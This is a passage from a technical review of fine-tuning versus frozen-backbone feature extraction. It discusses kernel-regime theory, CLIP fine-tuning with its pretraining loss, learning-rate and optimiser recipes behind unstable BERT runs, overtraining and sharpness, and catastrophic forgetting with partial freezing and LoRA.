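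In the lazy regime, the linear approximation stays accurate and the gradients barely change throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning behaves like a fixed-kernel method. The gradient entry for each weight acts as a fixed feature. The entries for a linear head's weights are the ordinary pretrained features, so fine-tuning amounts to linear probing with a far larger set of frozen features. It could beat an ordinary probe without learning new features as it would in the rich regime.

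The kernel also helps define "well-directed" updates. Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, show that the training error initially falls at a rate proportional to rᵀKr, where r lists the pretrained network's errors and K is the table of kernel values for the training examples. The rate is high when examples that need the same correction have similar gradients. This alignment between errors and gradients also lowers a known bound on test error, but they warn that the bound may not be informative for real networks.

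Malladi and colleagues connect this to prompts through χ, which is close to zero when the network already gives the right answer. They call a task natural if χ shrinks to zero as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide, which means that an infinitely wide network would solve the prompted task without fine-tuning. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task satisfies both conditions, given some technical assumptions about the network. A task with a randomly initialised head can't be natural, because the head's first answers are wrong at any width.

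### Where the kernel view held and failed

They tested the theory by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They also ran the kernel method without fine-tuning and counted a task as solved if the method reached 90% of the fine-tuned score. By that standard, it solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and on eight of those, fine-tuning itself also behaved like a kernel method. Their threshold for the linear approximation was fairly loose, since the approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

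With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel scored 89.2% on SST-2 and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. The gap was much larger on TREC, a dataset of questions to sort by type (77.8% against 93.2%), and on the inference datasets SNLI (65.5% against 77.3%) and MNLI (60.4% against 68.7%). Fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour on TREC, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI, and MPQA, which asks whether a short phrase is positive or negative.

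Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts. The one for TREC adds only a colon, and the one for MNLI and SNLI puts "Maybe" between two sentences where it makes no grammatical sense. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and some results don't fit it. Before any training, the prompted network was much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on MRPC and RTE (another inference dataset), where the kernel did well. If kernel behaviour depended on the network nearly solving the task at the start, we would expect the opposite. They acknowledge that inference tasks remain a mystery.

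Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning helps separate this explanation from distortion. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only three points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one. The head in the unprompted runs started from a linear probe, so random head weights can't explain the larger gap. Prompts therefore do more than supply a good head, at least in how they affect training.

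Kernel behaviour doesn't by itself show that the tasks match, because a penalty during fine-tuning can also produce it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) penalise movement away from the pretrained weights with strength λ, as L2-SP does. They prove that the weights then move a distance at most proportional to 1/λ, whereas the bound without the penalty grows with training time. The penalty keeps the network close to its linear approximation, but too large a λ can hurt performance on the target task.

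The theory explains why fine-tuning might be safe and efficient on a well-matched task, but not whether a good match helps fine-tuning more than it helps a frozen backbone. Malladi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with its kernel version, not with an ordinary frozen backbone, so their results don't answer that question either.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

CLIP offers a more direct test, because researchers can fine-tune it with exactly the loss it was pretrained on. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector of length one. For a batch of images with vectors f₁, f₂, … and captions with vectors g₁, g₂, …, its contrastive loss adds up, over the images,

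−log [exp(fᵢ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fᵢ·gⱼ)],

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged. (CLIP also rescales the products.) The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others.

In *Finetune like you pretrain* (FLYP), Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a robin", and continue training both of CLIP's encoders with its pretraining loss. A new image gets the label whose caption is closest to it. They compare FLYP with standard fine-tuning, which trains the image encoder and a linear head with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The head starts from CLIP's vectors for the class names rather than random weights.

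They used a Vision Transformer, chose settings by in-distribution accuracy and averaged the results of five runs. The scores below are accuracy in percent, except for iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals, where the score is F1 averaged over species.

| Test data | Linear probing | Standard fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
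| ImageNet, average of five shifted sets | 57.2 | 54.8 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| iWildCam | 44.5 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 31.1 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 35.6 |
| Satellite images | 48.2 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 30.5 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Flowers102 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 |

FLYP beat standard fine-tuning in every row. On the flowers and the shifted ImageNet sets, standard fine-tuning did worse than a linear probe, while FLYP did better. So whether fine-tuning or freezing works better can depend on the loss, even with the same backbone and target task. But LP-FT also beat the linear probe on both, and it uses cross-entropy, so matching the pretraining loss is not the only way to avoid the damage.

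Goyal and colleagues tried to find out which part of FLYP mattered:

- With cross-entropy in place of the contrastive loss, but with both encoders still training, iWildCam scores fell by 2 points in-distribution and 0.6 on new cameras.
- With the text encoder frozen, they fell by 2.5 and 1.3 points.
- Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet.
- When a batch contains two robins, the loss pushes each photograph away from the other's caption, although both captions are correct. Removing this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class set of tissue images.

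They conclude that the gain seems to come from matching pretraining exactly, but they describe the reason as an open problem. Their caution is justified, because every experiment starts from a network pretrained with a contrastive loss, and that loss might be better for fine-tuning however the network was pretrained. One could test this by taking a network pretrained with cross-entropy and fine-tuning it with each loss. If the gain comes from the match, cross-entropy should work better.

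A matching loss also doesn't prevent a network from learning shortcuts. *StarFT* (2025) found that CLIP models fine-tuned with FLYP on ImageNet picked up spurious correlations. It also questions whether such models can still match images with text that differs from the captions used in fine-tuning.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Seq vs Seq*, the cleanest recent comparison of objectives, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same data with the same recipe, at sizes from 17 million to a billion parameters. In each pair, the encoder learned to fill in hidden words and the decoder learned to predict the next word. Encoders did better at classification and search, and decoders did better at generating text. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder had trained to fill in hidden words on another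 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

This supports the claim that pretraining objectives have lasting effects on particular kinds of task. It is weaker evidence that matching the objective to the task helps, because encoders can use context on both sides of a word and decoders can't, and because choosing among three labels isn't much like filling in a word. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) trained 38 models and found that, for a fixed training budget, predicting next words first and hidden words afterwards worked better than predicting hidden words throughout. The best pretraining for a task may therefore include an objective that resembles the task less.

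Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* that tasks gain more from pretraining when they better match the pretraining objective. They adapted two networks to five tasks on prostate scans and found a strong correlation between match and gain. However, they measured match by how little the features changed during fine-tuning, so the result could equally mean that fine-tuning works better when it changes the features less. They also describe one network's encoder as frozen, which is hard to reconcile with the large changes they report in its features. Finally, they give identical gains for both networks on two tasks, 21.23% and 8.99%, but describe these gains as limited for one network and the largest for the other.

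*Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) comes closer to testing this explanation. It studies multilingual networks trained to produce similar features for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The gradients of that objective often conflicted with those of the target task or were nearly unrelated to them. Training only linear layers preserved the benefit of the earlier objective more consistently than fine-tuning the whole network did. The explanation predicts this result when the two objectives match poorly, because updates that serve the target task would then undo some of what the network had learned.

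## Explanation four: the training recipe decides

Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate, a schedule, an optimiser, a number of steps and an initialisation for the head. A bad choice can make fine-tuning perform worse than a linear probe, which has far fewer settings to get wrong. Some reported gaps between the two methods may therefore come mostly from how researchers ran fine-tuning rather than from the tasks. If one recipe suits some tasks better than others, bad tuning can be mistaken for an effect of task similarity.

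### One recipe for every task

In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) took a 101-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on seven datasets. They varied the learning rate η and the momentum m, which carries part of each step over into the next. Steps in a steady direction build up to 1/(1 − m) times their original size, so the quantity that mattered was the effective learning rate, η/(1 − m).

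The table gives the best effective rate for each dataset, the lowest error among eight settings, and the error under each of two fixed recipes. The best rates come from a wider search than the errors do.

| Dataset | Best effective rate | Lowest error (%) | Error at rate 0.1 (%) | Error at rate 0.005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 0.001 | 10.1 | 17.2 | 10.2 |
| Caltech objects | 0.005 | 11.6 | 14.9 | 11.9 |
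| Indoor scenes | 0.01 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Birds | 0.05 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| Flowers | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Aircraft | 1.0 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 |

The datasets near the top are generally closer to ImageNet. The usual default rate of 0.1 adds seven points of error on dogs and almost none on flowers, cars or aircraft, so it makes fine-tuning look bad on similar tasks. A rate of 0.005 makes it look bad on dissimilar tasks, because it adds seven points on aircraft and almost none on dogs. The same network and datasets could therefore support either side of the dispute about similarity, depending on which rate a researcher fixed.

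Li and colleagues didn't test a frozen backbone, so they didn't measure the gap between fine-tuning and feature extraction. Their similarity scores are also close together (0.84 to 0.89) and predict the best learning rate only roughly. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so small steps may work well on them partly because the backbone has already seen the images. Still, the result adds to the doubts about Khazem's pet scores, which came from a single learning rate.

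### Why BERT sometimes failed to train

The best-documented bad recipe is the one Devlin and colleagues originally recommended for BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT. It makes three passes through the data. On small datasets, its scores varied widely with the random seed, which determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) ran this recipe with 25 seeds per dataset. They then tried 20 passes and restored a missing correction in the optimiser.

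| Dataset | Original: average | Original: standard deviation | Original: best | Revised: average | Revised: standard deviation | Revised: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On RTE, the average run with the original recipe did worse than always choosing the more common label, which scores 53%. The revised recipe raised the averages by 6 to 17 points but the best runs by only 0.5 to 3.6, so it mostly prevented failed runs. Running one seed and reporting the best of 25 could have led to opposite conclusions about the same model.

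In the failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for a network that gives both answers equal probability. These networks hadn't learned even the training examples, so overfitting wasn't the problem. Their gradients were sizeable in the top layers but almost zero in the lower ones, so most of the backbone barely changed. By the end of training, the gradients in a successful run were nearly a hundred times larger than in a failed one.

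The missing correction was one cause. The optimiser, Adam, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the standard algorithm corrects them. The code released with BERT left this out. With the usual settings, the correction multiplies step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ),

which is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, those steps are 6.5, 3.2 and 1.3 times too large. Three passes through RTE take fewer than 500 steps, so the steps are too large for the whole of fine-tuning. On MNLI, which takes tens of thousands of steps, the problem affects only the beginning. In a test with 50 seeds, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, found that 48% of uncorrected runs on RTE scored below 55%.

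The other cause was too few training steps, which researchers had often mistaken for too little data. Mosbach and colleagues separated the two on SciTail, a set of inference problems made from science questions. BERT averaged 95.1% with the full training set of about 23,600 examples. With 1,000 examples, it averaged 69.8% after three passes and 87.5% after 71. Short training therefore accounted for about 18 of the 25 lost points, and having less data for only about eight.

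Zhang and colleagues also got large gains from longer training. On MNLI cut to 1,000 examples, training longer raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%. Resetting some of the top layers to random weights, without longer training, raised accuracy to 66.4%. They suggest that these layers are too specialised to the pretraining objective to be a good starting point.

Once the optimiser was corrected, penalising movement away from the pretrained weights made no noticeable difference, although earlier work had credited the penalty with stabilising BERT. The penalty may have helped before mainly by offsetting the optimiser's oversized steps, not by protecting valuable features. Starting from a model trained on a similar task was still a large advantage with the corrected optimiser. Training on MNLI before RTE, both of which are inference tasks, raised RTE accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%.

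These failures don't directly undermine the 2019 scores for BERT, because Peters and colleagues used BERT-base, which Mosbach and colleagues found to be stable. Bad training is a more plausible explanation for ELMo's losses, since ELMo needed special schedules such as gradual unfreezing. It can't explain why BERT gained from fine-tuning on MRPC and STS-B, because bad training makes fine-tuning look worse. To explain those gains, a sceptic would have to argue that feature extraction was badly tuned.

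### How the starting head limits feature change

The starting head is also part of the recipe. With LP-FT, someone has to decide how long to train it. Ren and colleagues show how this choice affects the features. If the network trains with cross-entropy on N examples, a small step of size η changes the features of input j by approximately

(η/N) Σₙ K(j, n) · Dₙᵀ · (yₙ − pₙ).

Here K(j, n) measures how much a change in the backbone that affects example n also affects input j, and Dₙ measures how the head's scores for example n respond to its features. The list yₙ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₙ lists the predicted probabilities. The initial energy is the average size of the last factor, ‖yₙ − pₙ‖, over the examples when fine-tuning begins. It limits how far the features move on average.

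Suppose the birdwatching club's new head gives each of the ten species a probability of 10%. The initial energy is then about 0.95. If the club first trains the head until it gives the correct species 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, the energy is about 0.01, which lowers the limit by a factor of about 90. But the limit is loose and relies on approximations.

The direction in which the features move also matters. A random head changes quickly in the first steps of fine-tuning, so it pushes the features in inconsistent directions. If the head has first had a moderate amount of probing, fine-tuning mostly stretches the features along directions they already had, which can separate the classes without otherwise rearranging the features.

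Ren and colleagues tested different lengths of probing before fine-tuning on a dataset of flowers. The scores are test accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | No probing | Best length of probing | 200 passes of probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo) | 77.0 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet with labels | 91.3 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.0 |

An intermediate length was best in every row. They chose it by validation accuracy from a range that included both extremes, so the size of the gain is more informative than its existence. The gain over the better extreme was between 0.6 and 3 points, and even smaller on some other datasets.

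The CIFAR-10 row is hard to explain by energy alone. After 200 passes, the linear head classified only 7% of the training flowers correctly, so the energy must still have been high. Yet fine-tuning from this head did 17 points worse than fine-tuning from a random one. Even with the best length of probing, the network was almost 29 points behind the one pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so tuning the head did not make up for unsuitable features.

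### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

How well fine-tuning works can also depend on how long pretraining lasted. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) took copies of the language model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It did only about as well as a version with half as much pretraining.

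They call this catastrophic overtraining. They tuned the learning rate separately for each copy, so the effect can't come from using one unsuitable rate for all of them. They didn't find the effect in a model with seven billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In a controlled test with a model of 30 million parameters, they again tuned the rate for each of six target tasks. With enough pretraining, results on the target task got worse for two of the six, and the fine-tuned model's ability to predict ordinary web text got worse for four.

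They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, including random noise. They prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose pretraining requires a feature to have strength a and the target task requires strength b. Until the network learns the feature, its absence adds a² to the pretraining error. If the network learns the feature and fine-tuning then changes its strength from a to b, it adds (b − a)² instead. With a = 1 and b = 3, that adds 4 to the error, compared with 1 if the network had never learned the feature.

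A feature that pretraining hasn't learned stays at zero during fine-tuning in this model, so it can't cause this kind of damage. Further pretraining therefore hurts when b is more than twice a, and does no harm when the two tasks need the same strengths. Dissimilarity still matters in this account because it affects how far fine-tuning has to move features that pretraining has already learned.

### Large steps and sharp regions

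*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* traces the problem to learning rates in both stages of training. The researchers fine-tuned four language models, each with about a billion parameters, at several constant rates and compared them at equal training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their features had also drifted further, measured by the angle between the main directions of variation before and after fine-tuning.

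The reason seems to be that a longer step moves the features in proportion to its length but lowers the loss less than proportionally. Suppose a step of length 1 lowers the loss by 1 unit and turns the features by 1 degree, while a step of length 2 lowers it by 1.5 units and turns them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 3 units then takes three short steps, which turn the features by 3 degrees in total, or two long steps, which turn them by 4.

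Whether a step is too large depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. If the loss is ½sw² for a single weight w, a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. Once ηs exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so a learning rate that is stable in a flat region can be unstable in a sharp one.

The researchers reproduced the loss of features in a diagonal network like that of Anguita and colleagues, where each feature's weight is the product of two trainable weights. The pretrained network used one group of the 100 features, and the target task needed another that partly overlapped with it. There were fewer examples than features, so many solutions fitted the target data. Small steps led to a solution that kept much of what pretraining had learned, as in lazy training. Large steps removed many of the features that the target task didn't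 need, as in rich training. At a fixed learning rate, runs that spent longer in sharp regions also forgot more.

This could explain overtraining, because sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Lowering the rate late in pretraining would then let sharpness rise further. The learning rate for SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, stayed constant for most of pretraining. Its sharpness was flat during that time and rose quickly when the rate began to fall. Feature drift and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point, so the learning rate decay may matter more than the amount of text.

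A direct test didn't confirm the link between decay and sharpness. When the researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without decay, sharpness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the different training data interfered.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that sharpness itself matters, because it deliberately changed sharpness with a pretraining method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The rise is therefore large if the weights move far or move in sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its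 pretraining loss by 0.1 with this method and 0.5 with ordinary pretraining, at the same loss on the code. Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

Most of these results concern retention, and none of the experiments included a frozen backbone. Still, they suggest that fine-tuning could work better on one backbone and feature extraction on another, even when both have the same architecture and training text. Longer pretraining might improve the frozen features while making the same network harder to fine-tune.

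### How much better tuning could explain

If the training recipe causes the apparent effect of similarity, that effect should shrink when researchers search equally hard for the best settings for each method, rather than using the same settings for both.

Something similar has happened with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants had used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the original method and nine variants separately, the best scores were within 1–2% of one another. Differences in tuning can evidently look like differences between methods. But LoRA variants are much more alike than fine-tuning and feature extraction are, so separate tuning may not close the gap between those two.

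This explanation also risks being true by definition. If the recipe can set the backbone's learning rate to zero, fine-tuning can reproduce feature extraction and never has to perform worse. The explanation is testable only if researchers choose settings as they would in practice, usually by accuracy on held-out data that resemble the training data.

Even then, this explanation can't account for an error floor like the one in Tahir and colleagues' linear model. It also can't explain why Khazem's frozen features did so much worse than fine-tuning on house numbers, since better fine-tuning settings could only widen that gap.

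The training recipe's role in poor out-of-distribution accuracy is less clear-cut. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data itself to choose among the learning rates they tried, fine-tuning did worse on average than linear probing. But LP-FT did better than both methods, and changing the optimiser or freezing one layer also helped. These are changes to the recipe too, so at least part of the lost accuracy comes from how the network was trained.

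## Explanation five: catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning, unlike feature extraction, can make a network worse at tasks it could do before. This forgetting doesn't necessarily explain why fine-tuning sometimes does worse than a frozen backbone, because comparisons of the two methods usually measure performance on the target task. The birdwatching club's network may still identify birds perfectly well even if it can no longer tell a lorry from a bus.

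The argument from forgetting to poor target performance needs four premises:

1. Fine-tuning changes weights on which earlier abilities depend.
2. The change destroys what those abilities need, rather than only making it harder to use.
3. The target task, or its test data, needs some of what the network has lost.
4. The target training data don't protect it.

The last two premises are hard to satisfy together. If the target task needs an ability, its training examples usually need it too, so losing the ability would raise the training error and gradient descent would tend to restore it. Both premises can hold when there are too few training examples to cover every ability the task needs, or when the test data differ from the training data, as sketches differ from the club's photographs. Even then, forgetting makes fine-tuning worse than feature extraction only if the harm from the lost ability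 outweighs the benefit of the new features fine-tuning learned.

Forgetting can explain the effect of similarity only if less similar tasks cause more of it. This would fit the view of Peters and colleagues that fine-tuning does badly on distant tasks. But a very distant task is the least likely to need what the network has forgotten, and forgetting doesn't always increase with distance.

### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

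Two experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* seemed at first to contradict each other. In one, image networks learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, then learned a second pair. They forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the other, the networks first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then a new pair of one kind. They forgot the old classes of that kind more than the other old classes.

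The researchers' explanation is that training a network only on objects doesn't push it to represent animals differently, so it uses much the same features even for an animal task. A network trained on both kinds learns to separate them, and learning new objects then does little harm to its performance on animal classes. Forgetting therefore depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's features, which depends on its earlier training as well as on the images.

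To vary similarity smoothly, they created the second task by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a very different one. The second task ranged from identical to the first to entirely new, and forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity.

A simple model can produce this pattern. Suppose the features stay fixed after the first task and only the output weights change. As in the kernel view of fine-tuning, a training step on a new example then changes the output for an old input in proportion to the product of the overlap between the two inputs' features and the network's error on the new example. This change is small when the tasks are very different, because the overlap is close to zero, and when they are nearly identical, because the error is close to zero. As a rough illustration, if the overlap is s and the initial error is 1 − s, the change is proportional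 to s(1 − s), which is 0.09 when s is 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.25 when s is 0.5.

Lee and colleagues found a similar peak in forgetting when they controlled task similarity exactly. Each task's correct answers came from a "teacher" network with one hidden unit. A "student" network with two hidden units learned from one teacher and then the other, with a separate head for each. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student could in principle solve both tasks perfectly by using one hidden unit for each, but it forgot much more of the first task when the angle was intermediate than when the teachers' input weights were identical or perpendicular.

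Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the peak in forgetting to how the student reuses its units. After the first task, one unit produces nearly all of the output and the other is almost inactive. If the second task is the same, the active unit already suits it. If the second task is unrelated, training mostly brings the inactive unit into use. If the tasks are moderately similar, the active unit partly suits the new task. Gradient descent then turns that unit towards the new task, which damages performance on the old one, and uses the other unit to make up the difference.

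Forgetting doesn't peak at intermediate similarity in every model. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) derives the expected forgetting for linear regression when the second task is a randomly rotated version of the first. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity when the model had far more parameters than it needed to fit the data, but it fell steadily as similarity rose when the model had barely enough.

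These networks and tasks are small, and nobody knows where ELMo and MNLI would fall on such a curve. But if forgetting caused the gap between the two methods, and large pretrained networks behaved like the overparameterised models, fine-tuning should perform worst relative to a frozen backbone when the tasks are moderately similar. Neither the 2019 rule nor the opposite rule of thumb predicts this.

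### Whether the forgotten features are gone

A drop in accuracy with the old head can exaggerate how much a network has lost. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, before training a new linear classifier for the first five classes on the networks' internal activations. The scores are percent accuracy on the first task.

| Network | Before the second task | After, with the old head | After, with a new classifier | Untrained network with a new classifier |
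|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.5 | 80.2 | 44.7 |
| ResNet | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| VGG | 79.7 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 54.3 |

The new classifier recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy. But it read activations from several depths of the network and relied more on the earlier layers after forgetting, so a new head on the final features alone might recover less. Returning only the top layers to their earlier weights restored much of the old accuracy, which shows that most of the damage was near the output.

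The new head's random initialization also caused part of the forgetting. Training only the new head for up to five passes over the data before training the whole network, as in LP-FT, reduced forgetting and hardly changed accuracy on the second task.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked how long such hidden information lasts. They used an artificial language in which every sentence starts as a single symbol. The symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four levels the sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. They pretrained a small Transformer on this grammar, then removed three of each symbol's six expansions and fine-tuned the model on sentences built from the rest. Fine-tuning therefore introduced no new rules.

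They tracked the deleted rules in three ways:

- They counted how often the model used deleted rules in the sentences it generated.
- They replaced a permitted expansion in a sentence with a deleted synonym and measured how much the features changed. If the model still treats the two as equivalent, the features should be nearly the same.
- They tested whether the model could use a context full of deleted rules to predict a continuation that followed the permitted ones.

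The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from about half to almost zero, but the features for deleted and permitted synonyms stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Predictions from contexts with deleted rules also stayed close to the best possible until the features began to diverge. Luo and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify symbols from the features of permitted rules and tested it on deleted ones. Its accuracy fell over the same long timescale.

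The two changes have different causes. The model stops generating deleted rules because the average gradient pushes steadily against them, while the features decay because random differences between training batches slowly move the weights. With learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt in t steps, while random pushes move it by about η√t. Dividing η by three should therefore make the rules take three times as long to disappear from the output and the features nine times as long to decay, which matched the results at the three rates tested. Changing the loss so that it no longer pushed down tokens that were already very unlikely did not affect the features' decay. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights kept the features intact without bringing the deleted rules back into the output.

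Luo and colleagues found a similar order of events in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped generating French well before 100 steps, but its features for French deteriorated only after about 100. When they fine-tuned code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found this delay only in limited cases, so it may be less reliable in larger models or on practical tasks.

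After the fast change but before the slow one, a new head has a good chance of recovering an ability because the features it needs are still there. Once those features have decayed, changing the head isn't enough. Retraining on the full grammar gave similar results, though from a single run. Between the two changes, the model relearned deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them, but by the end of fine-tuning it did so only at the top level. Relearning had begun to slow before the features changed, because the model was assigning the deleted rules lower and lower probability, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the features are gone.

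Throughout, the model kept improving on the sentences it was fine-tuned on. All four premises hold here, and forgetting made the model's predictions of permitted continuations worse only on unfamiliar inputs, where the context contained rules absent from fine-tuning.

### Freezing as protection

If forgetting comes from changing the backbone, freezing most of it should help. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and adds a scaled product BA to it, training only the tall, narrow matrix B and the short, wide matrix A. For a 768 by 768 matrix W, if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824.

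Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-base on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2 in turn. By the end, full fine-tuning had lost an average of 19.9 points on the first three tasks, while LoRA had lost 0.6. But full fine-tuning still had a higher average final accuracy over the four tasks, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

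With the forgotten points added back, accuracy just after learning each task averages about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common label would also score about 60% on these four datasets, so LoRA had apparently learned very little and had little to forget. Pandey gave both methods the same learning rate and three passes through the data, but LoRA often needs a higher rate. The comparison therefore shows little about how well LoRA protects a task that it has learned properly.

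Pandey also varied how much of BERT was frozen. Average forgetting was 14.8 points with 86.5% of the parameters frozen, 13.2 with 93.0%, 5.2 with 95.1% and 3.1 with 99.5%. The sharp drop near 95% came from freezing the attention weights in the last layer, so the location of the frozen weights may matter as much as their number. In a longer sequence of six tasks, forgetting with LoRA averaged only 5.6 points but was about 36 points on MRPC.

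Freezing a weight doesn't necessarily preserve the computation it belongs to, because changes elsewhere can alter that computation's inputs. Aguilar (2026) tested this in *What Should We Freeze?* with an image network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and adapted to house numbers. He froze the 70% of units that contributed most and cut every connection into them from units that could still change. The network kept 57.3% accuracy on its old classes and reached about 81% on house numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate kept only 32.6% on the old classes. Without the cuts, choosing the frozen units by their contribution was no better than choosing them at random.

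In a Transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared running representation, so such cuts are impractical. Aguilar instead estimated how much a small change to each weight would disturb later computation, and froze the weights with the highest estimates. He trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts at a learning rate chosen to put its old abilities at risk. The old-task score below is the lowest of the model's accuracies on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%.

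| Weights frozen | Old tasks (%) | New facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, before adaptation | 57.7 | – |
| None | 26.3 | 98.8 |
| Attention | 35.6 | 99.0 |
| Attention and a random 35% of the other main weights | 42.6 | 99.4 |
| Attention and the 35% with the highest scores | 50.2 | 99.0 |

Full fine-tuning reduced the model's performance on its worst old task almost to chance, yet the model learned the new facts as well as any of the partly frozen versions did. This is unusually clear evidence that severe forgetting can leave performance on the target task unharmed. Recalling invented facts probably depends little on the abilities the old tests measure, so a target task that depended on them more might have suffered.

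Aguilar also adapted DINOv3, an image network, to recognize three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. Full fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 72.8% to 2.5%. Freezing attention and the highest-scoring 35% of the other main weights kept that accuracy at 44.0% and gave 88.2% on the shapes. Freezing the whole backbone and adding new trainable units kept it at 72.5% and gave 86.8% on the shapes. With enough new capacity, the frozen backbone therefore came within two points of the partly trainable one on the target task and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images.

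### Losing the ability to learn from examples in a prompt

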